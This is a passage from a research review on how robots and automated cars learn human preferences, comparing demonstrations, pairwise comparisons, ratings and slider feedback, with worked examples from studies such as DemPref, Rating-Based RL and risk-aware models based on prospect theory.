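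A fixed correction would therefore help some users and annoy others. The car has to learn what each person wants as a passenger, but it could do this through comparisons, ratings or corrections to its driving.

### Corrections made while the car drives

Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, say the evidence is inconclusive on whether people prefer their own driving style, and cite two studies on each side. They avoid the problem by learning from drivers who are already using an automated system. The system controls the car's speed but leaves the steering to the driver, who can press a pedal or change the speed setting when she dislikes what it does. These corrections are short demonstrations of how she wants the automated car to behave.

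People tend to react late and then overreact, so the algorithm starts each pedal correction earlier on the road and averages the driver's speed with the system's. Suppose the car takes a bend at 60 km/h and the driver accelerates to 70. On the next trip, the car takes the bend at about 65. If she accelerates to 70 again, the speed will rise to 67.5 on the following trip, but if she leaves the pedal alone, it will stay at 65.

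Forty-three people tried the original system and then the adaptive one in a simulator. Their average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, with 34 people rating the adaptive system higher and six rating it lower. Their corrections affected 23% of driving time, down from 55%. Part of this drop was automatic, because the adaptive system remembered speed settings that drivers previously had to re-enter. But drivers also used the pedals less, for 12% of the time instead of 22%.

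Everyone tried the adaptive system second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Schwager and colleagues also did not test a system that copied each correction exactly, so the study doesn't show that averaging helped. It does suggest that people can demonstrate useful preferences from the position they will be in later. The system also learned accidental corrections, which drivers found irritating to undo.

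Comparisons could refine a driving style that a car has learned from demonstrations. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, used human driving data to guide which styles a car should ask its passenger to compare. In simulation, their method found a good style faster and tried fewer inadequate styles than methods without this data. They have not yet shown that real passengers benefit.

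### Choices under risk

Demonstrations can also mislead when the outcome is uncertain. Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fee. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about that chance and whether they had to answer within eight seconds.

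Most people stopped in every condition. According to Kwon and colleagues, stopping was the right choice when the chance of a red light was 95%, but the wrong one when it was 5%. At 5%, the ticket costs an average of $25, so accelerating is cheaper if the late fee is more than that. When one option was much better, people chose it in 93% of trials, so the bias matters most in close decisions.

A real driver might stop for reasons that the payoffs leave out, such as wanting to obey the law or avoid a crash. If participants considered those reasons when imagining the scene, stopping was not a mistake. In some questions, they also didn't know how likely the light was to turn red.

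In a second task, with clearer payoffs, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together, and the person could aim for one of two towers. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten people practised, then built towers with the robot, and chose the stable one in 75% of trials.

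The stable tower is suboptimal only in the narrow sense that it scores one point less on average. Someone who builds one tower and wants to be sure of scoring something has good reason to choose it. A robot that assumes she wants only the highest average score will misread her choice. The noisily rational model assumes that she chooses the option with the higher average reward at least half the time. If she usually chooses the stable tower, the robot can explain this only by inferring that the tower has some extra value to her, perhaps because she likes its shape.

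In the laboratory, this kind of error got in people's way. When the robot assumed that its partner was noisily rational, it often reached for the same cup. When it took its partner's attitude to risk into account, the pair finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance.

### How prospect theory explains the choices

Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics, to predict such choices. The theory replaces rewards and probabilities with estimates of how people perceive them. For a gain R with probability p, the formulas are

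v(R) = R^α

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If α is less than 1, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. If γ is less than 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The formulas for losses are similar but include an extra number, λ, for how much more losses matter than gains.

Kwon and colleagues give the example of choosing between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. Suppose α is 0.88 and γ is 0.61.

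| | $100 for certain | 80% chance of $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | $100 | $104 |
| Perceived value of the prize | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Weight given to winning it | 1 | 0.607 |
| Perceived value of the option | 57.5 | 44.0 |

The gamble pays $4 more on average than the certain $100, but this person values it the same as a certain $74 and so takes the $100. The same formula gives a 5% chance a weight of about 13%, which could explain why drivers stop for a light that will probably stay yellow.

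However, with the same α and γ, the theory wrongly predicts that people will choose the unstable tower. It weights that tower's 20% chance of standing as if it were 26%, which makes the tower worth 15.7 and the stable one only 14.0. The theory predicts the stable tower only if α is below about 0.81. A robot therefore needs to estimate α and γ from people's choices, but these extra parameters also make it easier for the theory to fit whatever people happened to do.

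Kwon and colleagues ran a stricter test with 17 people who played two maze games. They fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and used them to predict that person's moves in the other. The risk-aware model predicted better than the noisily rational one. Twelve of the 17 players gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. Because people sometimes seek risk like this, a robot can't correct for their biases by assuming that everyone exaggerates danger, but a correct model of each person's bias can help it learn.

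### Whether comparisons inherit the bias

Bıyık and colleagues cite this research as a reason to distrust demonstrations in uncertain conditions. But only the laboratory participants built their towers by hand. The online participants watched five videos of each tower, in which the stable tower always stood and the unstable one stood once, and then said which they would build. That is close to a comparison. Both groups showed the same preference, so the bias will probably also affect a user's answer when a robot asks her to compare two risky plans.

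Users normally compare videos of finished trajectories. Each video shows what happened, so the user has no gamble to evaluate, which removes one source of bias. But the robot still has to choose between risky plans later, and a video of a success doesn't show how often the plan fails.

Suppose a robot arm can reach a pad by a direct path or a detour. The user values a direct motion that misses a nearby box at 2 points, one that bumps the box at −20 and the detour at 1.5. The direct path bumps the box in 5% of attempts, so it is worth 0.9 points on average and the detour is better. But if the robot shows her the detour and a direct motion that misses the box, she is more likely to choose the direct motion. If the robot treats that choice as a preference for the direct path, it will score an average of 0.6 points less per attempt than if it took the detour.

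The robot also needs to know how bad a bump is. The detour is the better plan only if a bump is worth less than −8. Asking her to compare a bump with the detour would not show whether it is, because she would prefer the detour even if a bump were worth −5. A better question would ask her to compare a motion that bumps the box and lands on the pad with one that avoids the box but stops 50 cm short. If she loses 0.2 points per centimetre from the pad, the second motion is worth −8. If she prefers it, a bump is bad enough to justify the detour.

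The reply can therefore work if the robot asks about failures as well as successes and knows how often each plan fails. The user then doesn't have to judge a probability, but she may do so anyway. When she watches a video of the gripper passing 1 cm from the box, she may choose the detour because the direct motion looks dangerous, even though nothing went wrong. Her answer includes her estimate of the risk, which the robot might mistake for a dislike of small gaps. The passengers in the driving studies may have done the same when they preferred larger gaps between cars. Kwon and colleagues did not test comparisons between finished trajectories, so it is unclear how much of the bias would remain in them.

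### When the user misjudges how the machine responds

A person with a clear goal can still give a bad demonstration because she is wrong about what her actions will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the example of a driver who accidentally skids on an icy road because she expected the car to respond as it would on dry ground.

Suppose a user is steering a robot arm towards a pad. She releases the joystick when the gripper is over the pad, expecting it to stop immediately, but it coasts another 4 cm. If the robot interprets her input as though she knew about the coasting, it will infer that she wanted to stop 4 cm past the pad. More demonstrations won't correct this if she makes the same error each time.

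Reddy and colleagues assume that people choose actions in the noisily rational way, but according to what they believe will happen. In their model, the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is a possible next state, R is the immediate reward, V is the value of continuing from s′, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards (unrelated to the γ in prospect theory). Standard inverse reinforcement learning calculates the average from the machine's real behaviour, while Reddy and colleagues calculate it from the user's beliefs about that behaviour.

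To learn those beliefs, the robot first watches the user attempt tasks whose goals it knows. If she tries to stop the arm at 20 cm and 40 cm but it ends up at 24 cm and 44 cm, the robot can infer that she doesn't expect the arm to coast. When the arm later stops at 34 cm in a task with an unknown goal, the robot can infer that she was aiming for 30 cm. Several practice tasks help because, with only one, the robot could explain her actions just as well by supposing that she thinks every action leads straight to the goal.

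In simulation, the standard method learned the wrong rewards from users with false beliefs, while the new method recovered accurate ones. Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. On a 7-point agreement scale, they gave an average rating of 6.4 to the statement that they understood how to complete the task, but only 2.8 to the statement that their intended actions were carried out.

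The researchers' program estimated where each player expected an action to take the spacecraft, then chose the action that would really take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often, and their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose to 5.3. This suggests that the program had learned something about what players intended. But it modelled them as playing a slower game than the real one, and players who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't react in time might look much the same, so some of the difficulty may have come from the controls. The experiment with real people also didn't test whether the method learns their rewards correctly.

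Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations because a user who watches two finished motions can see where the gripper stopped, and doesn't have to predict how the arm responds to a joystick. She could also watch a replay of her own demonstration, notice that the gripper went 4 cm too far, and move it back. But she can still misjudge what a video doesn't show. If the video ends just after the robot leaves a glass near the edge of a table, her answer depends on whether she thinks the glass will fall.

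## Experiments that set ratings against comparisons of robot behaviour

Scoring finished motions avoids the difficulties of demonstrating them just as much as comparing them does. The case for comparisons over ratings therefore depends on how well people judge motions in each way. Few experiments have tested this on robot motions, and in the best-known one a computer program produced the scores.

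### Scores without human error

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking people to compare clips one or two seconds long. They write that they chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they give no figures for the consistency of either.

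"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether comparisons or scores worked better for training. One version of the learning program received comparisons between clips of behaviour, and the other received each clip's total reward. In both versions, a program with access to the true reward supplied the answers. Comparisons worked much better for the simulated robots, but neither kind of answer was consistently better in the Atari games.

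These scores contained no errors, so the result doesn't show how well people score. The scores also held at least as much information as the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that scores did worse because the rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard to fit. Suppose three clips earn 1, 2 and 100 points. If the learning program predicts 90 for the last clip, its squared error is 100. If it swaps its predictions for the first two, the squared errors add up to only 2. Training will therefore mainly reduce the error on the large number and may leave the small ones in the wrong order. Converting the scores into comparisons before training would avoid this problem.

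The later paper *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) also used a program as the teacher. It compared a method that learns from scores with PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons. The score-based method did as well or better on every task, although PEBBLE received more than three times as many answers. But each score covered an attempt of 300 time steps, while each comparison covered two clips of 50. A person would have to watch as much footage for one score as for three comparisons, so the advantage is much smaller if we count viewing time instead of answers.

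Christiano and colleagues tested how useful human comparisons are. They trained robots on 700 answers from people and compared the results with training on answers from a program. Depending on the task, the human answers were typically between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient. With the Ant robot, people did better than the program, apparently because they had been instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, and for two of the robots one of the researchers gave the answers. Nobody collected human scores, so there is no equivalent figure for scoring.

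In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel and colleagues (2014) successfully used noisy human ratings to teach a robot to grasp. Christiano and colleagues chose their queries on a similar principle, asking about clips whose estimated reward was most uncertain. The grasping result shows that ratings can be useful even when they are noisy, but testing them against comparisons requires people to give both.

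### The same people rating and comparing

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked 20 people to teach simulated robots using both ratings and comparisons. Seven taught a robot to run, seven taught another to swim, and six taught a third to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order with a ten-minute break in between. The clips again lasted one or two seconds. The first row of the table gives the paper's average speeds, and the other rows follow from it.

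| | Rating | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per minute | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Time per answer | 4.3 s | 6.9 s |
| Time per clip | 4.3 s | 3.4 s |
| Answers in 30 minutes | about 420 | about 260 |

White and colleagues conclude that rating is easier and more efficient than comparing. People took less time per answer when rating, but less time per clip when comparing. Similarly, Shah and colleagues found that online workers finished the same set of items sooner when they compared them. A rating with two grades conveys at most one bit, as does a comparison, so being able to give more ratings than comparisons in the same time is an advantage only if people rate about as accurately as they compare.

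Christiano and colleagues' contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare two clips of the same length, about as long as the participants in this study took to rate one clip. Practice and interface design may therefore affect speed as much as the type of question does.

The simulations of running and swimming had built-in reward functions that matched the goals participants were given, so White and colleagues could measure how well the robots learned. Robots trained with ratings did about as well as those trained with comparisons, or better. One person's ratings produced a very poor runner, with a final reward below −10, while every other runner finished above zero and most above 20. Among the three most successful participants for each task, ratings were consistently ahead. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if ratings give more variable results, the best three can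 look better even when the average is no higher.

Robots learned the backflip with both methods. The researchers themselves judged videos of the best robots and thought ratings had produced the better flip. One researcher also taught the running and swimming robots with both methods. Ratings gave better results in the same amount of time, but the researcher taught each robot only once with each method.

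The study did not measure how consistent people's answers were. White and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may change as people tire or lose attention, and leave measuring this to future work.

### A rating as a comparison with a standard

The model that White and colleagues use shows how closely a two-grade rating resembles a comparison. For any number of grades, they calculate the probability of each grade from the clip's estimated reward and the boundaries between grades. With two grades, their formula simplifies to

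P(rated good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − B)))

Here R is the clip's reward rescaled to between 0 and 1, B is the boundary between bad and good, and k is higher for people who make fewer errors. This is the noisily rational model with k in place of β and the boundary in place of a second clip. A person with a k of 30 has a 95% chance of rating a clip good if its reward is 0.1 above the boundary.

The robot can't observe the boundary, so it estimates it from the share of clips the person called good. If she rated 30 of 100 clips as good, the robot places the boundary between the 30th and 31st highest estimated rewards. This accounts for people who are strict or lenient throughout, but not for someone who becomes stricter halfway through, because a single boundary cannot fit both halves of the session.

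Ratings can work better with more grades, up to a point. One of the researchers rated clips of the running robot on scales with two to eight grades, and the robot learned better with three to seven than with two or eight. The main study used two grades, so it may have understated how well ratings can work. White and colleagues think that when there are too many grades, people find it hard to give each one a clear meaning. This agrees with the psychologists' finding that people can reliably identify only a few levels of most simple qualities.

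*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that does not use fixed boundaries. R4 draws one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by estimated reward and compares the ranks with the grades. If it draws a bad clip (grade 0), a neutral one (1) and a good one (2), but ranks the neutral clip lowest, the bad and neutral clips are each one place out and the average squared error is 2/3. Training adjusts the reward function to reduce this error.

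R4 uses ratings as a source of comparisons. If someone rates ten clips good and ten bad, her 20 ratings imply 100 comparisons between a good clip and a bad one, five times as many as she would give by making 20 comparisons directly. The 100 are not independent, since rating one clip wrongly makes ten of them unreliable. Ratings also can't show which of two good clips is better, so White and colleagues propose starting with ratings and then using comparisons to refine the result.

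The grades in R4 can also change during training. At first, several grades separate the poor motions, and these merge into one low grade as the robot improves. Kharyal and colleagues connect this with how people adjust their standards over time. They also prove that R4 keeps exactly those reward functions that agree with the order of the grades, assuming the person puts every clip in the right grade.

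In a study by R4's developers, people rated clips from two robot tasks, and R4 learned better from these ratings than White and colleagues' method did, although results varied a lot between participants. A result that favours ratings or comparisons may therefore depend on which learning method the researchers used for each.

### Saying how much better one motion is

Users can also say how strongly they prefer one motion to another. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot motions with a slider between them. Users left the slider in the middle if they had no preference and moved it towards the motion they liked better. Their model of a user who makes no errors is

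ψ = (R(A) − R(B)) / (αδ)

Here ψ is the slider's position, from −1 to 1, and δ is the largest difference in reward between any two available trajectories. α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily the user moves the slider all the way to one end. If the formula gives a value below −1 or above 1, the slider stops at that end.

In the earlier example of the arm, the pad and the box, trajectories A, B and C have rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. If these are the only trajectories available, δ is 3, and two users with the same preferences might answer as follows.

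| Pair | Difference in reward | Slider if α = 1 | Slider if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| A and C | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A choice would show only the order of each pair, but the first user's slider also shows that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. The robot has to estimate α, because it would otherwise infer that the second user had stronger preferences. Wilde and colleagues prove that, if users make no errors, the worst-case error after slider answers is never larger than after choices for the same queries.

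Wilde and colleagues tested the slider by having people teach a robot to serve a drink. The motions differed in the drink, the speed, the height of the path, the position of a pan, and whether the drink passed over the pan or behind it. Eighteen people took part in the first experiment and 14 in the second. They gave ten answers with the slider and ten by choosing between two motions. When choosing, they could also answer that the two motions were about equal. After using each method, they watched the motion the robot had learned.

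| Experiment | Answer | Prediction of ten further slider answers | Final motion fits preferences (1–5) | Ease of answering (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries, 18 people | Slider | −36.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Random queries, 18 people | Choice | −51.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Active queries, 14 people | Slider | −28.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Active queries, 14 people | Choice | −46.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The third column gives the logarithm of the probability the robot assigned to the user's later answers, so numbers closer to zero are better. The slider improved prediction in both experiments. People found choices easier than the slider, and the differences in how well they liked the final motion were not statistically significant. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task was simple enough for the robot to find a good motion from ten answers of either kind.

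The prediction test may favour the slider, because a robot trained on a user's slider answers has data on how readily she moves it to the end. To check, Wilde and colleagues repeated the analysis of the first experiment with a test set of half choice questions and half slider questions. The slider still did better, but the slider questions in the test may still have favoured it.

The slider answers also seem to have been noisy. The slider had 21 positions, and a robot that gave each the same probability would score about −30.4 on ten answers, assuming the table uses natural logarithms. The robot trained with the slider and active queries scored only slightly better, but it had little room to improve. Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the errors at 0.35, based on a pilot study with three people. That is about a third of the distance from the middle of the slider to one end.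 With errors that large, even a robot with a perfect model of the user's rewards would score only about −27 on ten answers away from the ends.

The slider suggests that people can give useful information about the size of the difference between two motions. A robot can collect some of the extra information in ratings while still showing people two motions side by side. The slider does not test whether people can rate a single motion, because they always see two.

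### Gaits that people judge by feel

A person wearing a powered exoskeleton can't easily demonstrate the gait she wants, because the machine moves her legs. She judges each gait by how it feels, and since she can't try two at once, she has to compare the current one with her memory of the last.

Tucker and colleagues used comparisons to find comfortable exoskeleton gaits in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2020). A later method, *ROIAL* (2021), collects ordinal grades as well as comparisons. In his thesis, Bıyık treats the grades as a supplement to comparisons, not a replacement. A low grade can show that a gait is unacceptable, which a comparison can't. Because ROIAL uses both kinds of answer together, it supports collecting both more than relying on either alone.

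A robot that combines several kinds of feedback needs a model of how people give each one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives models for six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. It follows Jeon and colleagues in treating feedback as a choice from a set of options, and models a rating as choosing a number for one trajectory.

### Whether rating takes more effort

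Some researchers prefer comparisons because they think rating is hard work, even if people can do it accurately. In *APReL*, a paper on a software library for learning from comparisons, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) write that ratings impose "higher cognitive loads" on users than comparisons and rankings do, but they cite no measurements of workload.

White and colleagues asked participants after each half of the experiment how hard they had worked, how successful they had been and how frustrated they felt. Participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, and thought they had done the task better with ratings. They liked the two methods equally, though, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more of a challenge.

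The ratings in that study only asked people whether a clip was good or bad. That may well be easier than choosing between two similar clips, but scoring a clip out of ten might not be. Wilde and colleagues found that people thought a slider was harder to use than a simple choice, even though both methods showed them two motions of the same kind. Effort may therefore depend more on how fine an answer people have to give than on whether they are rating or comparing.

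Other studies measure workload for only one kind of answer, or collect far more answers of one kind than the other. Participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues reported a low workload when rating clips, but the study did not measure workload for comparisons. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) reports a low workload for comparisons. Participants compared 40 pairs of vibration signals by touch in just under 13 minutes on average, and rated the workload at 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 20.

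Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, found that comparisons were very tiring for ten adults with paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot fetching items in a kitchen and gave feedback in three ways. They filled in a questionnaire to pick settings for the robot's behaviour, such as its speed, in seven situations, compared pairs of settings, and described in their own words what they liked and disliked.

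| Method | Average time | Amount completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Own words | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Comparisons | 30 min (time limit) | About 41 of 153 |

Participants reported a much lower workload when they used their own words than when they made comparisons, and the questionnaire was also undemanding. But Shankar and colleagues asked for every possible comparison within each situation, without using active querying to reduce the number. They argue that these users would find comparisons too demanding even with active querying. The questionnaire didn't test ratings in the usual sense, because people chose the settings they wanted and did not score the robot's motions. Nobody finished the comparisons, so the researchers could not compare the behaviour that each method would have produced.

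The people who judged vibrations and the people who watched the kitchen robot each answered about 40 comparisons, but the first group found it easy and the second found it exhausting. Each comparison took about 19 seconds for the vibrations and about 44 for the robot. The second group also had severe physical impairments and more than 100 comparisons still to do. A robot designer can't assume that comparisons are easy just because each one needs a single choice.

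One argument for comparisons is that they suit people who cannot steer a robot. Many people with paralysis could answer a few well-chosen comparisons, but a long series may exclude some of those who most need an alternative to demonstrations.

### Separating the question from everything else

Few studies of robot motion isolate the effect of the type of answer people give. White and colleagues had the same people rate and compare, but at the same time they changed whether participants saw one clip or two, what question they answered, and how the robot learned from their answers. Wilde and colleagues showed two motions and used the same model of the user throughout, but they did not ask for ratings.

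An experimenter could separate these effects by asking people to score motions and to choose the better one, both when the motions are shown one at a time and when they are shown side by side. If scores were less accurate than choices only when people saw the motions separately, the robot could show two motions together and ask for a score for each, to learn the size of the difference and whether either motion was acceptable. If scores were less accurate even side by side, that would be stronger evidence that scoring itself is the problem. Converting the scores into comparisons, as Shah and colleagues did, would let the robot learn from both kinds of answer in the same way.

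The experimenter would also need to measure accuracy directly. This is fairly easy in the running and swimming tasks, because the simulation can calculate the true reward of every clip. They could take pairs of clips in which a person rated one good and the other bad, check how often the good one had the higher reward, and then check how often the preferred clip did in comparisons. The 14 people who taught those two robots gave thousands of answers of each kind, which might already be enough for a first estimate.

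Tasks with a correct answer are useful for measuring errors, but they are less like the questions a home robot would ask. For personal preferences, the experimenter could hold back some of each person's answers and test how well the rest predict them. The held-back answers should include both ratings and comparisons, because using only one kind would favour the method that asks that kind of question.

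## Experiments that set demonstrations against comparisons

A demonstration carries more information than a comparison, but it may be a poor guide to what the user wants. To find out which matters more, an experimenter has to let people teach the same robot both ways. Cui, Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, observe that researchers had proposed many kinds of feedback but said little about how they compare. Palan and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests. Their method, DemPref, starts with demonstrations and continues with comparisons.

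### How DemPref uses both kinds of feedback

The user first demonstrates the task. The robot then updates its belief about her reward weights w:

belief in w ∝ exp(β_D × total reward of the demonstrations under w)

β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations, which a designer can set low if people demonstrate badly. The robot then shows the person pairs of trajectories and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief after each answer. Palan and colleagues expect the demonstrations to narrow the search quickly and the comparisons to make the result accurate.

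DemPref's formula leaves out the sum over all feasible trajectories that Jeon and colleagues divide by. It therefore favours weights that give the demonstration many points, even if those weights also give the alternatives many points.

In the example of the arm, the pad and the box, suppose the user wants the arm to balance accuracy and clearance. She demonstrates trajectory A, which stops 5 cm from the pad and stays 25 cm from the box. The robot initially assigns equal probability to each of the same three sets of weights as before, and uses a β_D of 0.2.

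| What the user may want | Reward for A | Belief after 1 demonstration | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A balance | 1.5 | 32% | 22% | 12% |
| Mostly accuracy | −0.5 | 21% | 7% | 2% |
| Mostly clearance | 3.5 | 47% | 72% | 87% |

A is better for her than B or C, but each repeated demonstration makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer. If the robot divided by the sum over A, B and C, its belief that she mostly wants clearance would reach only 57% after five demonstrations.

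### How many queries a demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues first tested DemPref with simulated users on three tasks. They measured how closely the learned weights matched the true weights in direction. They also counted how many queries the robot needed without a demonstration to do as well as it did with one demonstration and 10 queries.

| Task | Queries needed without a demonstration | Queries saved by one demonstration |
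|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 30 | 20 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 | 25 |
| Reaching a goal with a Fetch arm | 20 | 10 |

These figures probably overstate what a person's demonstration is worth, because the demonstrations came from a program that knew the true reward function and searched for the motion with the highest reward.

Extra demonstrations helped less reliably. Starting with three instead of one improved learning in the landing task, but in the driving task it helped only during the first ten or so queries. On the arm, three demonstrations did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality demonstrations, because the arm is harder to control. But a program produced the demonstrations, with nobody steering, so it must have searched badly. The shortcut in the formula may also have contributed, because it can mislead the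 robot even when the demonstrations are good.

They also tested a version in which the user ranks the demonstration alongside two new motions, and her favourite of the three takes the demonstration's place in the next query. When the first demonstration was poor, it took well over 25 ordinary queries to match 10 of these in the driving task, and about 20 in the landing task. When it was good, it took about 20 and 15, respectively. Some of this gain probably comes from asking for a ranking of three motions instead of a choice between two.

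### Fifteen people and a keyboard

In the main experiment, Palan and colleagues had 15 people teach a real Fetch arm with seven joints to move its gripper as close as possible to a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Participants steered the arm with a keyboard after some practice. Each taught the robot once with five demonstrations, from which it learned by inverse reinforcement learning, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 queries. The researchers balanced the order in which participants used the two systems.

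The robot then practised in simulation with each learned reward function. Participants watched the real arm make three attempts with each one, in a scene slightly different from the one used for teaching. They judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred DemPref for training a robot in future (both p = .0201).

The researchers had chosen the numbers of demonstrations and queries so that a simulated user would teach the robot about equally well with either system. DemPref's advantage with real people therefore suggests that human error damages demonstrations more than comparisons. Many participants struggled with the controls. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes a choppy demonstration that did not fully reach the goal, even though the person giving it had extensive experience of controlling robots.

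In the experiment, replacing four of five demonstrations with 15 comparisons improved the result, but nobody taught the robot with comparisons alone. Participants could also control the arm only with a keyboard, so the result might have been different if they had guided it by hand.

The robot that learned only from demonstrations also failed in an unexpected way, often making no attempt to reach the goal. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the robot in one of the test scenes than during teaching.

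Suppose that reaching for a pad brings the gripper 60 cm closer to it but lowers the gripper's average distance from a box by 20 cm. If the user values each centimetre closer to the pad at 0.2 points and each centimetre of distance from the box at 0.1, the reach gains 12 points and loses 2. A robot that has wrongly learned a value of 0.7 for distance from the box expects to gain 12 points and lose 14, so it stays still.

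According to the Stanford AI Lab post, low-quality demonstrations caused this behaviour. In their paper, Palan and colleagues describe it as overfitting to the training scene, and expect better features and more varied scenes to overcome it. If they are right, the experiment partly measured how well each method works with a narrow set of examples. DemPref did better, but they leave a rigorous test of that advantage to future work. If the inverse reinforcement learning baseline used the same shortcut as DemPref's first stage, the shortcut could also explain why the baseline overvalued clearance, and five demonstrations would have made the problem worse than one.

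Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = .297), even though they had to steer the robot only once. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each query, so participants waited about 11 minutes for 15 queries. One participant quoted by the Stanford AI Lab said the demonstration-only system took less human time overall. Another found it hard to tell what they were being asked in the comparisons.

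### Which questions to ask, and when to stop

A follow-up paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), traces some of the confusing queries to how DemPref chose them. DemPref used a rule called volume removal, which looks for pairs of motions where, by the robot's estimate, the person is about equally likely to choose either one. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues prove that two identical motions satisfy this rule perfectly. Volume removal would therefore rate the earlier query about B and D, with its expected split of 53–47, slightly below a worthless query about two identical motions.

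The follow-up replaces this rule with information gain, the measure that picked the query about B and D. Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in driving and tossing simulations and 12 people on the Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 queries chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the queries chosen for information gain easier in all three tasks (p < .005). In the two simulations, they also preferred the final motion the robot learned from those queries. The earlier experiment used volume removal, so its results may understate how well comparisons can work.

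The follow-up cites later research suggesting that queries chosen by information gain, although easy to answer, can make users think the robot has not understood something it has already learned.

Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A demonstration is equally informative whenever the user gives it, but the robot can choose better queries once it has seen one. They prove that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as the reverse order. This is clearest for a single query. With several, the robot picks only the best next query, and they acknowledge that choosing queries this way has no theoretical guarantee when the robot maximises information.

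In simulation, the order made little difference, although starting with the demonstration was consistently better. Leaving the demonstration out did much more harm, especially with few queries. The theorem treats the demonstration as fixed, but a real user might demonstrate better after seeing how the arm moves in some queries.

A second theorem gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer assigns each query a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when

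expected information − cost < 0

for even the best remaining query. If each answer costs the equivalent of 0.1 bits, the robot would ask about B and D, which it expects to yield 0.42 bits, but would not bother with a query worth 0.07.

It is hard to say how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this value on 100 simulated users so that the robot would stop asking questions once its estimate had levelled off. With this value, the robot stopped at close to the best time for another 100 simulated users, but the researchers did not test the stopping rule with real people.

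The rule does not cover when the user should stop demonstrating. The follow-up leaves the best number of demonstrations open and warns that too many imprecise ones can do harm. A single demonstration gave reliable improvements in every task where the follow-up varied the number.

### Learning to do better than the demonstrations

A robot that treats demonstrations as nearly optimal may copy its teacher's limitations. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) instead learn a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, which can let the robot surpass its teacher.

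Suppose a user tries three times to move a robot to a pad with a joystick, and stops 15, 10 and then 5 cm short. If she ranks the third attempt best and the first worst, the robot can infer that closer is better and go all the way to the pad, although she never managed to. A robot that treats each attempt as nearly optimal might conclude that she wants it to stop about 10 cm away.

Ranking also lets a user reject her own behaviour, as many of the student drivers did when they rode as passengers. But the robot has to infer which difference between the demonstrations explains the ranking. If her best attempt was also her fastest, the robot may infer that she likes speed and move faster than she wants. It could test this by asking her to compare a fast reach with a slow one that stops in the same place.

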